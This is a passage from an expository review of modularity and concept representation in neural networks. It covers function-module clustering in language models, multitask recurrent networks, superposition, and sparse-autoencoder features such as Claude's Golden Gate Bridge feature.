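Both localizers and minimal pairs need someone to decide in advance which domains to look for. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, let an algorithm find the groups. They ran a varied set of requests through three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights and recorded how strongly each unit u responded to each text s, compared with its usual response. Call this A_us. The algorithm sorts the units into groups U₁ to U_K and the texts into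 matching groups S₁ to S_K, so as to maximise the product of two quantities:

ξ = Σₖ Σ_{u∈Uₖ, s∈Sₖ} A_us / Σₖ |Uₖ||Sₖ|

B = K / Σₖ (1 / (|Uₖ||Sₖ|))

ξ is the average response of units to the texts in their own group. B is large when the groups are of similar size. If two groups contain 100 combinations of unit and text each, B is 100, but if they contain 190 and 10, it is 19. The algorithm moves one unit at a time to the group that raises the product most, then does the same with the texts, and repeats this until nothing moves.

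The resulting groups matched recognisable subjects such as programming, mathematics and writing. With 20 groups instead of 10, writing split into creative, formal and professional groups. The programming, mathematics and science groups lay close together, which agrees with Han's finding that code and arithmetic share units.

This is evidence that some grouping by subject exists without anyone specifying the subjects, but it is weaker evidence for modules. The researchers chose K, the algorithm had to put every unit in exactly one group, and B favours groups of equal size, so the method would divide any network into tidy parts. Given only the average activation of 15 groups in the largest model, a classifier identified a text's category 82% of the time. It reached 79% with groups from a standard clustering method, so the category is easy to predict from almost any sensible grouping. Yu and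 colleagues evaluated the groups by their activations, but showing that programming depends on the programming group would require ablation. The groups also match the kinds of request in the data more than kinds of thinking. For example, translation is a task people give chatbots, but the brain has no network dedicated to it.

The four domains in Han's study come from neuroscience, which guards against choosing them to fit the models. But the researchers assigned the tasks to the domains themselves, and they acknowledge that many of the tasks have never been tried in a brain scanner. The grouping by overlap was also fixed at four clusters, so it could test the four domains but could not show whether three or seven would fit better.

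### Interference as an explanation

One proposed explanation for specialisation in brains is that neural activity uses a lot of energy, and a brain saves some by using only a few cells for each task. A language model's training objective doesn't penalise active units, so Han and colleagues conclude that specialisation, such as the separation of grammar from physics, can arise without pressure to save energy.

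They propose interference instead. Near the end of a detective novel, predicting the next word may require grammar, deduction, a guess at someone's motives and an idea of where a bullet could have gone. If the same units had to represent all of this at once, the signals could get mixed up. Interference can also occur during learning, when an adjustment that helps with one task damages another. A small calculation shows how. A training step on task A moves the weights by −η∇L_A, where ∇L_A collects the rates at which the loss on A changes with each weight. To a first approximation, the loss on task B then changes by

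ΔL_B ≈ −η · (∇L_A · ∇L_B)

If the two tasks depend on different weights, the product is zero and learning A doesn't affect B. If they require opposite changes to shared weights, the product is negative and learning A raises the loss on B. If they require changes in the same direction, the product is positive and learning A also improves B. Interference should therefore separate conflicting tasks but not compatible ones, which is consistent with the sharing between arithmetic and code.

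This account is plausible, and Dobs and colleagues' networks for faces and objects suggest something similar in vision. But the evidence comes from models that were already trained, and no experiment in Han's study varies the amount of interference. One could train two models with the same architecture, one on documents that keep grammar and arithmetic separate and one on documents that mix them, and see whether the second model divides the two more sharply.

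A competing explanation is that modularity comes from the training data. Sums, stories and computer programs mostly appear in different documents with different vocabularies, and this separation alone could lead a model to form separate groups of units. *Decodable But Not Detachable* argues that the granularity of the training data determines how modular a model becomes.

The training data also weaken the comparison with the brain, because the models could have picked up the pattern from human writing, as with cheater detection. It is hard to say how much of a division between brain networks would carry over to a model through text. Han and colleagues liken the result to bats and birds evolving wings independently, which would suggest that modularity is a general solution for intelligent systems. A model trained on material that no person wrote, such as generated proofs and physical simulations,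 would be a better test of that claim.

Instruction tuning could also sharpen the divisions, because developers often train on separate sets of mathematics, code and conversation at this stage. Han's team cites earlier work in which a model's circuits stayed largely the same through such tuning, but did not repeat its own analysis on untuned versions.

### When the divisions form

Following a model through training can show whether its division into modules exists before learning or results from it. In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) followed two language models, T5 and the Switch Transformer. They used 576 small problems of three kinds: telling two senses of a word apart, recognising true facts, and standard language tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review. For each problem, they measured how well each unit's activation alone predicted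 the answer, and listed the 1% of units in each layer that predicted it best.

Problems of the same kind shared many units in the trained models, but in untrained models the overlap was about 1%, the amount expected by chance. The researchers then sorted T5's units into groups that work together and added noise to the groups most useful for a set of tasks. Disturbing about 3% of all groups reduced accuracy by nearly 30%, to the level of guessing. When they disturbed more than 6% of the units in the last four layers, choosing whole groups harmed performance more than choosing the same number of units individually.

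To see when the groups formed, Zhang and colleagues trained both models from scratch for 200,000 steps and saved a copy every 5,000. They ranked the groups by how well they predicted each answer, then compared the rankings from consecutive copies. The correlation reached 0.9 after about 15% of training for groups, and after about 75% for individual units. The researchers conclude that training first sets up a coarse modular structure and then fills in the details.

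Averaging doesn't fully explain this result. An average over many units is steadier than a single unit, but random groups of the same size settled later than the real ones. Comparing neighbouring rankings doesn't prove that the early groups were also the final ones, because rankings that change only slightly every 5,000 steps can still drift a long way over 170,000.

Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, looked more closely at the very start of training. They trained Pythia-410M, a 410-million-weight model, and applied attribution patching at every step. They used 14 of Han's tasks: eight in language, four in physical reasoning and two in social reasoning. Each list contained 983 units, or 1% of the total. They measured overlap as the fraction of one list's units that also appeared in the other, so their percentages are not comparable with Han's.

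At step 0, with random weights, two of the tasks already shared 15.3% of their units, when chance would give 1%. These tasks are almost the same. Both ask for a singular or plural noun after "this" or "these", and they differ only in whether the noun has a regular plural (boys) or an irregular one (axes). Li and Li call the map of modules "pre-carved", but this overlap does not show a division between language and reasoning.

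Shared words can produce such an overlap even in a network with random weights. The first factor in the attribution formula is the difference between a unit's activations on the two prompts. Here the prompts differ in the same word in both tasks, so a unit that responds differently to "this" and "these" in one task will do so in the other. Suppose that this factor is identical for the two tasks, that the second factor is random and unrelated between them, and that both factors follow a bell curve. The two lists of the top 1% would then share about 7% of their units, because a large first factor makes a unit more likely to appear on both. Any similarity between the possible answers would increase the overlap further.

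A third task, which puts an adjective before the noun, as in "this bad dish", supports this explanation. At step 0 it shared under 3% of its units with either of the other two tasks. Its first-layer units all had an attribution of exactly zero. Attribution patching is applied at the last word before the answer, which in this task is "bad" in both prompts. Feed-forward units in Pythia's first layer receive only the word at their own position, so their activations cannot differ between the prompts. However, this explanation doesn't account for why the first layer kept its attributions when Li and Li inserted a random word in place of the adjective, and they do not identify the cause.

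The words in the problems also help explain why Zhang and colleagues found no overlap before training. Most of their problems were about different words, and they did not compare pairs of prompts that differ in the same word. In their trained Switch Transformer, the lowest layer they studied grouped problems about similar words, but the highest layers did not.

During training, the overlap between the two noun tasks grew in two jumps. In one run, it rose by 6.7 percentage points at step 19 and by 15.4 at step 80, and then stayed between 53% and 61%. A second run had similar jumps at slightly different times. Individual units kept joining and leaving the overlap. Of the roughly 2,300 units that were ever in it, 165 were in it both shortly after the first jump and at the second, and more than 1,100 joined or left at least three times.

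Li and Li argue that interference cannot be the origin of modules, because the partition exists before learning. Their evidence doesn't establish this. At step 0 they found an overlap between two versions of one grammar exercise, but most of the final overlap developed during training, when interference could have played a role. They also looked for signs of conflict between the tasks' gradients. In one run, gradient agreement collapsed as the shared group expanded, then recovered, but in the other the effect was much weaker.

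The study is a small preprint based on two runs of one model, which differed in numerical precision and perhaps in other ways. The model made almost no progress on the physical tasks in the steps recorded. The study's best-supported result on modules may be that these tasks overlapped no more with each other than with tasks from other domains, except for a brief burst around step 20. GPT-2 likewise lacked divisions between the kinds of reasoning it could not do. Li and Li predict that in a model with 2.8 billion weights, the physical tasks will start sharing units only after the model has begun to learn them.

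## Small recurrent networks trained on many tasks

Researchers can train small recurrent networks, most of which have only 256 units, hundreds of times to find out which design choice makes units specialise. Doing the same with a large language model would be too expensive. Specialisation in these small networks depends heavily on the function that turns a unit's summed input into its activation, a built-in choice unrelated to any task.

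### Twenty tasks in one network

In a recurrent network, the units feed back into one another, so the network's activity depends on what it was doing a moment earlier. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, use the update rule

h(t+1) = (1 − α) · h(t) + α · f(W_rec h(t) + W_in u(t) + b) + ξ(t)

where h(t) is the list of all activations at step t, u(t) is the input, the W's are weights, b is a list of biases, f is the activation function and ξ is random noise. With α at 0.2 and steps of 20 milliseconds, a unit left to itself keeps 80% of its activation from one step to the next and only about 11% after a fifth of a second. To remember anything for longer, the units have to sustain one another through the recurrent weights W_rec.

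Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues (2019) used such networks to study why the brain has several areas, as Yang explains in the Simons Foundation's *Multitasking Neural Networks Balance Specialization With Flexibility* (2019). They trained a single network on 20 tasks, most of them known from animal experiments. The network receives directional stimuli, a signal to wait or respond, and a rule input that identifies the current task. It responds with a direction. In the Go task, the correct response is the direction of the stimulus, and in Anti it is the opposite direction. In DM1, the network receives two stimuli and must respond with the direction of the stronger one. Other tasks add a delay or require the network to judge whether two stimuli match.

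Yang and colleagues measured how much each unit's activation varied across stimuli in each task. The units fell into about 15 clusters, each involved in a subset of the tasks. Ablating one cluster harmed the Anti tasks, and ablating two others harmed decisions about one type of stimulus each. Another cluster was active in decisions both with and without a delay. The clusters therefore correspond more to steps that several tasks share than to whole tasks.

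Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, identified some of these steps. They trained networks on 15 similar tasks and looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that stay the same as long as the input does. Tasks that required remembering a direction all used the same ring of fixed points, with one place on the ring for each direction. Tasks that required remembering only a category shared two fixed points, one per category. Ablating the cluster responsible for delayed responses harmed only tasks with a delayed response. It distorted the fixed points during the response but not during the stimulus.

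Much larger networks without noise showed the same sharing, so it was not a way of coping with too few units. It also came from learning, because the pattern of which tasks used similar units was more alike across trained networks than between trained and untrained ones.

### Changing only the activation function

To find out what makes clusters form, Yang and colleagues trained 256 networks with every combination of four activation functions, two architectures, two kinds of starting weights and several strengths of two penalties, one on weights and one on activity. The activation function mattered most. Two of the four have no upper limit: the function that turns negative sums into zero, and a smooth version of it called softplus,

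f(x) = log(1 + eˣ)

which resembles the curve relating a biological neuron's input to its firing rate, according to *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*. Over 80% of the networks with these functions had more than five clusters. The other two level off for large inputs. They are tanh, which runs from −1 to 1, and a version of tanh with the negative half set to zero. About 80% of the networks with these had only two clusters, the fewest that the method could return.

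This comparison has a flaw. None of the plain recurrent networks with either form of tanh learned all 20 tasks, so those figures apparently come from the other architecture, which has extra gates to control its memory. Saha and colleagues made a cleaner comparison. They trained plain recurrent networks on 11 of the tasks, some with softplus and some with tanh, and both kinds got over 95% of trials right on every task. To see whether a unit favours task A or task B, they used a measure from Yang's study, the fractional task variance:

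FTV = (V_A − V_B) / (V_A + V_B)

V_A is the variance of the unit's activation across trials of task A, and V_B is the same for task B. Saha and colleagues counted a unit as specialised if its FTV was above 0.5 or below −0.5, meaning one variance is more than three times the other. For Anti and DM1, 74% of units were specialised in networks with softplus and 30% in networks with tanh. The tasks, the number of units and the objective were the same, so the data alone cannot determine whether units specialise.

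Driscoll and colleagues found the same groupings of tasks in tanh networks, which Yang and colleagues had treated as lacking this kind of organisation. Driscoll's group argued that the clusters existed but did not line up with individual units.

### Modules that no unit belongs to

Two units are enough to show what this means. Suppose that one function of a network depends on a number a and another depends on a number b, and that the units carry them as

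h₁ = (a + b)/√2 and h₂ = (a − b)/√2

The rest of the network can recover both numbers, since a = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and b = (h₁ − h₂)/√2. If a and b vary equally, both units have an FTV of zero, so neither looks specialised.

If a is 4 and b is 2, then h₁ is about 4.24 and h₂ about 1.41. Setting h₁ to zero changes a from 4 to 1 and b from 2 to −1. Setting h₂ to zero changes both to 3. Either ablation therefore damages both functions. Subtracting a/√2 from both units instead removes only the direction that stands for a. The activations become 1.41 and −1.41, which gives a = 0 and leaves b at 2, so the first function is lost without affecting the second. Removing the direction for b likewise leaves a intact. The network therefore has a perfect double dissociation that ablating single units cannot reveal.

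Here the directions for a and b are at right angles, so rotating the axes is enough to separate them. If h₁ = a + b and h₂ = b, a change in a moves the activations along (1, 0) and a change in b moves them along (1, 1). No rotation can line the axes up with both directions, because they are 45 degrees apart. A more general linear map can separate them, with h₁ − h₂ and h₂ as the new coordinates.

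Saha and colleagues searched for all three kinds of separation. They multiplied the activations by a matrix Q and divided the result into parts for task A and task B and a remainder. Depending on the kind of separation, they restricted Q to reordering the units, to rotating the axes, or to invertible linear maps with a limit on how unevenly they stretched the space. They adjusted Q until a simple linear readout could produce the right answers to A from the first part and to B from the second. Sparse autoencoders are also used to find directions across many units, but for large numbers of single concepts rather than two functions chosen beforehand.

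The researchers then ran the network with one part set to zero at every time step and measured its accuracy on both tasks. They summarised the results in a double-dissociation index:

DDI = max( min(Δ₁_sel, Δ₂_sel) − max(Δ₁_col, Δ₂_col), 0 )

Each Δ_sel is the accuracy lost on a task when its own part is removed, and each Δ_col is the collateral loss, the accuracy lost on a task when the other task's part is removed. The index takes the smaller of the intended losses and the larger of the collateral ones, so one clean ablation cannot make up for a messy one. These are the values for Anti and DM1:

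| Level of the search | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Individual units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, ablating the units with the strongest preferences damaged the other task at least as much as the intended one. A more thorough search for a good grouping of units raised the index only to 0.08. Rotating the axes raised it to 0.37, so the two tasks depend on partly separate subspaces. Even the softplus network separates better after a rotation, although most of its units are specialised. A value of 0.73 is close to the highest one could expect, because answers within 36 degrees of the target count as correct and a network answering at random would therefore get a fifth of trials right.

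Another task requires the more general map. The network sees noisy motion and colour together, and a signal indicates which one to judge. In ten tanh networks, grouping units and rotating axes both gave an index near zero, while a general linear map gave an average index of about 0.26. With the general map, removing the motion part lowered accuracy on motion from 87% to 51%, about chance, but accuracy on colour only to 84%. Removing the colour part lowered accuracy on colour to 56% and on motion to 85%.

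### Whether a flexible search finds modules anywhere

A linear map of 256 activations has 65,536 adjustable numbers, so the search might produce a separation in any network, whether or not the network uses it.

Ablation on held-out trials addresses much of this worry. The search can change the map but not the network's weights, which determine how the network behaves once part of its activity is removed. Saha and colleagues also measured accuracy on 500 trials per task that they had not used for fitting. If the map had fitted only chance patterns in the earlier trials, there would be no reason to expect the ablation to disable one task and spare the other on new trials.

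Their controls support this. For each of the ten motion-and-colour networks, they tried 100 random maps that stretched the space exactly as much as the learned map did, and the average index was 0.0009. Maps fitted after shuffling the correct answers reached 0.01. The search should fail for DM1 and a version of DM1 with a delay, because both need the same comparison of two stimuli, and it did. The best index for that pair was 0.05 with softplus and zero with tanh, whatever settings the researchers tried.

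The values in the table are still somewhat optimistic. They come from a single pair of tasks that the researchers chose because the two have nothing in common. During fitting, the researchers kept whichever version of the map did best on an approximate form of the index. The figures for general linear maps are also the best over all the settings they tried.

The researchers name two functions, and the search finds a way to disable each separately. Held-out ablation can therefore show that the two are separable, but not that the network is divided into these parts and no others. The parts also depend on the rest of the network. In the motion-and-colour networks, removing the remainder, which belongs to neither function, lowered accuracy on both by about 15 percentage points. The remainder resembles unit D in the toy network, which both tasks needed.

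### Content and style, grammar and meaning

Saha and colleagues applied the same idea to larger models, but without ablating anything. For vision, they repainted 100 photographs in 100 artistic styles and passed them through Swin-Base, an image transformer. They had trained a map on other pictures to put content in one subspace and style in another. For each picture, they then retrieved its 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace. Pictures in the same style were 16 times as common among the neighbours in the style subspace as among those in the content subspace. Pictures with the same content were 5 times as common in the content subspace as in the style subspace. Both ratios were close to 1 when the map could only reorder units, and when the researchers trained a general map on shuffled labels. Most other vision models gave similar results, but ResNets hardly separated content from style.

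For language, they compared sentences with the same grammatical template and sentences with the same meaning in Pythia-410M. With a general linear map, the meaning subspace ranked a grammatical match first only 6% as often as the grammar subspace did. When the map could only reorder units, the figure was 67%. Han and colleagues found largely distinct units for language and reasoning, but grammar and meaning are both part of language and seem much harder to separate at the level of units. The separation by meaning is less impressive than the separation by grammar, because paraphrases often share words.

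Retrieval is weaker evidence than ablation because, like selectivity, it cannot show that the model uses the information. In the motion-and-colour networks, Saha and colleagues found single directions that predicted the strength of the motion and colour signals well (R² of about 0.77), but removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. They suggest removing the content subspace from a vision model to see whether the model stops recognising objects but can still judge textures.

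### Why units sometimes line up with functions

It is odd that softplus networks so often separate functions along the directions of individual units if any set of directions would work. Driscoll and colleagues suggest that functions which might interfere with each other end up in orthogonal directions, and that when activations cannot be negative and the training objective penalises activity, the directions of individual units incur the smallest penalty.

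Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, turned a similar idea into a theorem. Their network takes in several numbers, the sources s, and encodes them in a larger number of units z, from which it must recover the sources exactly. Both steps are linear and no unit may go below zero. Among all codes that meet these conditions, the best one minimises

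average of |z|² + λ · (|W_in|² + |W_out|²)

where W_in and W_out are the encoding and decoding weights and λ sets how much weights cost relative to activity. The question is when every unit in the best code depends on at most one source.

The answer depends on the bias that each unit needs to keep its activation from going negative. Take two sources that are each −1 or 1, with all four combinations equally common. If each source has its own unit, the activations are s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1, and the average of |z|² is 4. In a rotated code, as in the example with a and b, one unit carries (s₁ + s₂)/√2. Both sources are sometimes −1 together, so this unit needs a bias of √2. The other unit needs the same bias, and the average of |z|² rises to 6. Now suppose the data contain only the points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The sources never reach their minimum together, so the rotated units need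 only half as much bias.

| Data | One source per unit | Rotated code | Either code, if activations may be negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four corners | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| No corners | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The last column fits the tanh networks. A unit whose activation can be negative needs no bias, so both codes are equally efficient and training does not favour confining functions to single units.

The general condition compares a mixed unit with the separate units that could replace it. Measure each source from its average, and choose its sign so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. The best code then has one source per unit exactly when, for every mixture w of two or more sources,

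(min w · s)² + Σⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ wⱼ wₖ ⟨sⱼ sₖ⟩ > Σⱼ (wⱼ · min sⱼ)²

where the minima are over the data and ⟨sⱼ sₖ⟩ is the average product of two sources. The left side is the cost of the mixed unit's bias plus a correction for correlation, and the right side is the cost of the separate biases. For an equal mixture in the example, the condition is 4 > 2 with the corners, which is true, and 1 > 2 without them, which is false.

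The condition always holds if every combination of extreme values occurs in the data, even if some combinations are rare and the sources are correlated. For instance, the costs stay at 4 and 6 when the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are four times as common as the other two. This is why the paper's title refers to range and not independence.

The proof first shows that mixing sources within a unit never lowers the weight penalty. For a given strength of encoding, that penalty is smallest when the sources are encoded in directions at right angles, as they already are in a code with one source per unit. Mixing can therefore help only by reducing activity. If the inequality holds for every mixture, splitting any mixed unit lowers the activity penalty, so the best code has no mixed units. If the inequality fails for some mixture, the activity penalty can be lowered by adding a barely active unit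 with that mixture to the unmixed code and slightly reducing what the other units encode. The weight penalty hardly changes because it was already at its minimum, so the best code must contain mixed units, whatever the value of λ.

Dorrell and colleagues found the same tendencies in networks that the theorem does not cover. They trained a nonlinear network to report which region of an image contained a single lit pixel and where in that region the pixel was. When they kept activations from going negative and penalized activity and weights, different units handled the two answers. Leaving the extreme combinations out of the data made units mix the two answers, but leaving out the whole diagonal did not. Without these constraints, the network did not separate the answers even when they were independent.

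The theory also suggests that some units that appear mixed may each follow a single variable the experimenter doesn't know about. In another simulation, a network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit followed one object. To an experimenter who knew about only two of the objects, the units for the third appeared to respond to a mixture of those two.

The theory only partly explains the multitask networks. The version of tanh without negative values should favour single units too, yet Yang and colleagues found few clusters with it, and the strength of the activity penalty made little difference. Their network also never performs two tasks at once. If the number that one task uses stays in the middle of its range during the other task, the data resemble the table's lower row, where the theory favours mixing. Softplus networks may avoid this by using the rule input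 to push a unit's activation close to zero whenever its task is idle. A linear network cannot do that because its rule input shifts the activation by the same amount whatever the stimulus, so it cannot hold the activation near zero.

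## The Golden Gate Bridge feature and other concepts spread across neurons

The small recurrent networks could perform a whole task in a subspace spread across many units. Language models can similarly spread a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge across many units, although the first concepts researchers found in these models were in single units.

### Concept units in language models

The best-known early case is the sentiment neuron. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on over 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next byte, which is usually the next character. When they gave the network film reviews, the values of one unit separated positive reviews from negative ones. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with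 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. When they held the unit at a positive or negative value during text generation, the network produced reviews with the matching tone, though the negative ones sometimes included a cheerful sentence.

The network had no labels marking which reviews were positive. But Radford and colleagues chose training text to resemble the text they wanted to classify, and whether customers are pleased affects the wording of almost everything they write in a review. Tracking the tone is therefore very useful for predicting the next character. Training the same architecture on encyclopedia articles would show how much the unit depends on the choice of reviews.

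Units can also respond to images in a model that learned only from text. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-J, a text-only language model with 6 billion weights, connected to an image encoder that had learned only from pictures. A single linear map connected the two, and it was trained on captioned pictures while GPT-J's weights stayed fixed. The map turned each of a picture's 196 patches into a vector that GPT-J received in place of a word.

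Schwettmann and colleagues tested whether the map alone translates a picture of a horse into something close to the word "horse" before it reaches GPT-J. They looked up the words nearest to the map's output vectors, and these matched the picture no better than the words nearest to random vectors did (19.17 against 19.22 on a measure of agreement between text and picture). The translation therefore happens inside GPT-J, where the researchers found units that respond to particular image content and make related words more likely. One unit in layer 14, for example, responds to horses. Ablating the 6,400 units with the highest attribution, about 1.4% of those in the feed-forward layers, lowered the probability of the caption's first noun by 80% on average, while ablating 6,400 random units from the same layers hardly changed it.

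Since GPT-J's own weights did not change, these units must have learned their functions from text, and training on captions only adjusted the map to activate them. So CLIP's joint training on pictures and captions is not the only way to get units that link the two. But 6,400 units is a lot for one noun, and many are not specific. *Supplemental Material for Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* lists one that promotes the words "animals", "embryos", "kittens", "mammals" and "eggs". The sentiment neuron now looks more like a special case than a typical example of how networks store concepts.

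### Three concepts in two units

A network can represent more concepts than it has units by using overlapping combinations of units, which is called superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated this in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

Suppose two units have to carry three concepts, each of which is either present or absent. Give the concepts three directions, 120 degrees apart:

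v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), v₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The activations h are the sum of the directions of the concepts that are present. To read concept i, the next layer computes max(0, vᵢ · h), which should be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not.

If only the first concept is present, h is (1, 0). The three products are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and because negative products become zero, the readings are correctly 1, 0 and 0. If the first two concepts are present, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. If all three are present, their contributions to h cancel out and all the readings are 0. The code is therefore perfect for concepts that never occur together and gets worse the more often they do.

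The obvious alternative is to give two concepts a unit each and ignore the third, always guessing the same value for it. If each concept is present with probability p, independently of the others, the average squared errors are

superposition: 1.5p² + 1.5p³

one concept ignored: p(1 − p)

Superposition is better whenever p is below 1/3. At a p of 1%, its error is 65 times smaller.

Concepts don't have to share the units equally. Another arrangement gives the first concept a unit to itself and puts the other two on the second unit with opposite signs. The first concept is then always readable, but the other two cancel out when they occur together. Let the second and third concepts each be present 1% of the time, and let "three times as important" mean that errors on the first concept count three times as much in the loss. The total error over 10,000 inputs is:

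| First concept, compared with the others | All three share both units | First concept has its own unit |
|---|---|---|
| Equally common and important | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Twice as common | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Three times as important | 2.5 | 2.0 |

For rare concepts, a separate unit is worthwhile roughly when

p(I + 1) > 3q

where p is the first concept's frequency, q is the frequency of each of the others, and I is its importance relative to theirs. A concept can thus earn its own unit by being common or by being important. Sentiment in product reviews is both, which may be why it had one. Dravid and colleagues' competition between concepts for units in vision models works in much the same way.

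The calculation only gives the first concept a direction at right angles to the others, and rotating all the directions together would carry no penalty here. Whether that direction lines up with a single unit depends on factors like the activation function, as it did in the softplus and tanh networks.

Large models have far more room for superposition than two units do. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so a great many concepts can have directions that barely interfere with each other.

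### How a sparse autoencoder finds the directions

Examining units one by one will miss most concepts stored this way. A sparse autoencoder searches for their directions instead. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used this method on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They recorded activations halfway through the model, in the residual stream, the running total of what the layers have added so far.

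Call one such list of activations x. The autoencoder's first layer computes an activation for every feature i in a large dictionary:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

where eᵢ is a list of learned weights and cᵢ a learned bias. Its second layer tries to rebuild x by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its activation, and a constant b:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise the average, over many tokens, of

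L = |x − x̂|² + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ |dᵢ|

The first term rewards an accurate copy. The second penalizes every active feature, so that only a few are active for any token, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the length |dᵢ|, training could avoid the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

In the example with two units, the activations are (−1/2, √3/2) when only the second concept is present. A dictionary that contains the direction v₂ can reproduce them with one feature at an activation of 1, for a penalty of λ. A dictionary that contains only the positive and negative directions of the two units needs two features, at activations of 0.5 and 0.87, for a penalty of 1.37λ. Both reproduce the activations exactly, so the penalty makes training favor the dictionary with the concept's own direction, even though no one supplied a list of concepts.

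Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the copies of Claude's activations rebuilt from them accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

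### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

One feature in the largest dictionary represents the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes it as a "specific combination of neurons" that activates when the model encounters a mention or a picture of the bridge. A later edition of the main paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), reports that nearly all of the feature's strongest activations are on references to the bridge. It activates more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. The researchers also tested the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. In each language, the bridge feature was the most active feature on average. It also responded to pictures, even though the autoencoder was trained only on activations from text.

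The Golden Gate Bridge feature may be less specific than its name suggests. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the feature is mostly active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. CLIP's Trump unit was similar, with high activations clearly tied to Trump and lower ones much more mixed. Templeton and colleagues reply that the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most. This is reasonable for a single feature, but weak activations could still matter when later layers combine many of them.

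The researchers fixed the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum while Claude answered questions, and Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Later layers therefore associate this direction with the bridge. But ten times the maximum is far outside normal use, and amplifying a feature cannot show whether the model depends on it. Testing that would require removing the feature and checking how well Claude can still talk about the bridge.

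Other features in *Scaling Monosemanticity* came closer to such a test. One is active on many kinds of error in computer code. When the researchers amplified it, Claude invented an error message for correct code. When they set it to a large negative value, Claude gave the output that faulty code would have produced without the error. In another experiment, Claude had to complete the sentence "John feels" after a text in which John says he wants to be alone. The researchers set each active feature to zero in turn. The two that most increased the likelihood of "sad" relative to "happy" were a feature for wanting to be alone and one for sadness.

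Few features closely match a single unit. The researchers compared a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary with every unit in the preceding feed-forward layers. For 82% of these features, the best-matching unit had a correlation of 0.3 or less. OpenAI found no San Francisco unit in CLIP, but Claude's smallest dictionary has a San Francisco feature. That feature splits into two in the middle dictionary and eleven in the largest, so the number of concepts a researcher finds depends partly on dictionary size.

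### Common concepts and missing boroughs

How often a concept appears in the data strongly predicts whether it has a feature. *Scaling Monosemanticity* examined 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Elements that appear often in the text almost always had a feature, and those that rarely appear did not. A concept had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, which had about 12 million live features, that is slightly less than one mention per 12 million tokens.

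A simple argument leads to much the same rule. Suppose that having a feature for a concept lowers the autoencoder's loss by g each time the concept occurs, and that the concept occurs in a fraction p of tokens. The feature then lowers the average loss per token by p · g. If g is similar for all concepts, the best dictionary with N features covers the N most common concepts. Under Zipf's law, which the paper mentions as a possible explanation, the n-th most common item has a frequency of roughly c/n, where c is a constant. The rarest concept with a feature would therefore have a frequency of roughly c/N, and doubling the size of the dictionary would halve that frequency.

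But this argument is about the autoencoder's training and would hold even if Claude represented every concept equally well. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether Claude's training data or the autoencoders' determine which features appear, because the two mixtures of text are much alike. A dictionary can also lack features for things Claude knows. Claude could list all of London's boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. Researchers could separate the effects of the two datasets by training autoencoders on the same Claude model, using text that mentions the elements at different frequencies. If rare elements gained features when they appeared more often in that text, the threshold would be weak evidence about how Claude learned.

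### Interpretable features from random weights

A more basic challenge is that sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features in networks that have learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on three versions with random weights:

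- the model as it was before training;
- a copy with every set of trained weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- a similar copy that kept the trained vectors for converting words to activations and back.

As a control, the researchers also used the trained model but gave each token a new random input vector every time it occurred.

They used a language model to score 100 features from each autoencoder. The model read passages that activated a feature and wrote an explanation of what the feature responds to. It then used the explanation to judge whether marked tokens in other passages activated the feature. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

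In the 6.9-billion-weight model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near 0.5. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of trained and random networks about equally well in many settings. The trained and random scores differed more in the smallest models. A feature can therefore be easy to explain even if the model did not learn it, just as a face-selective unit can appear without training.

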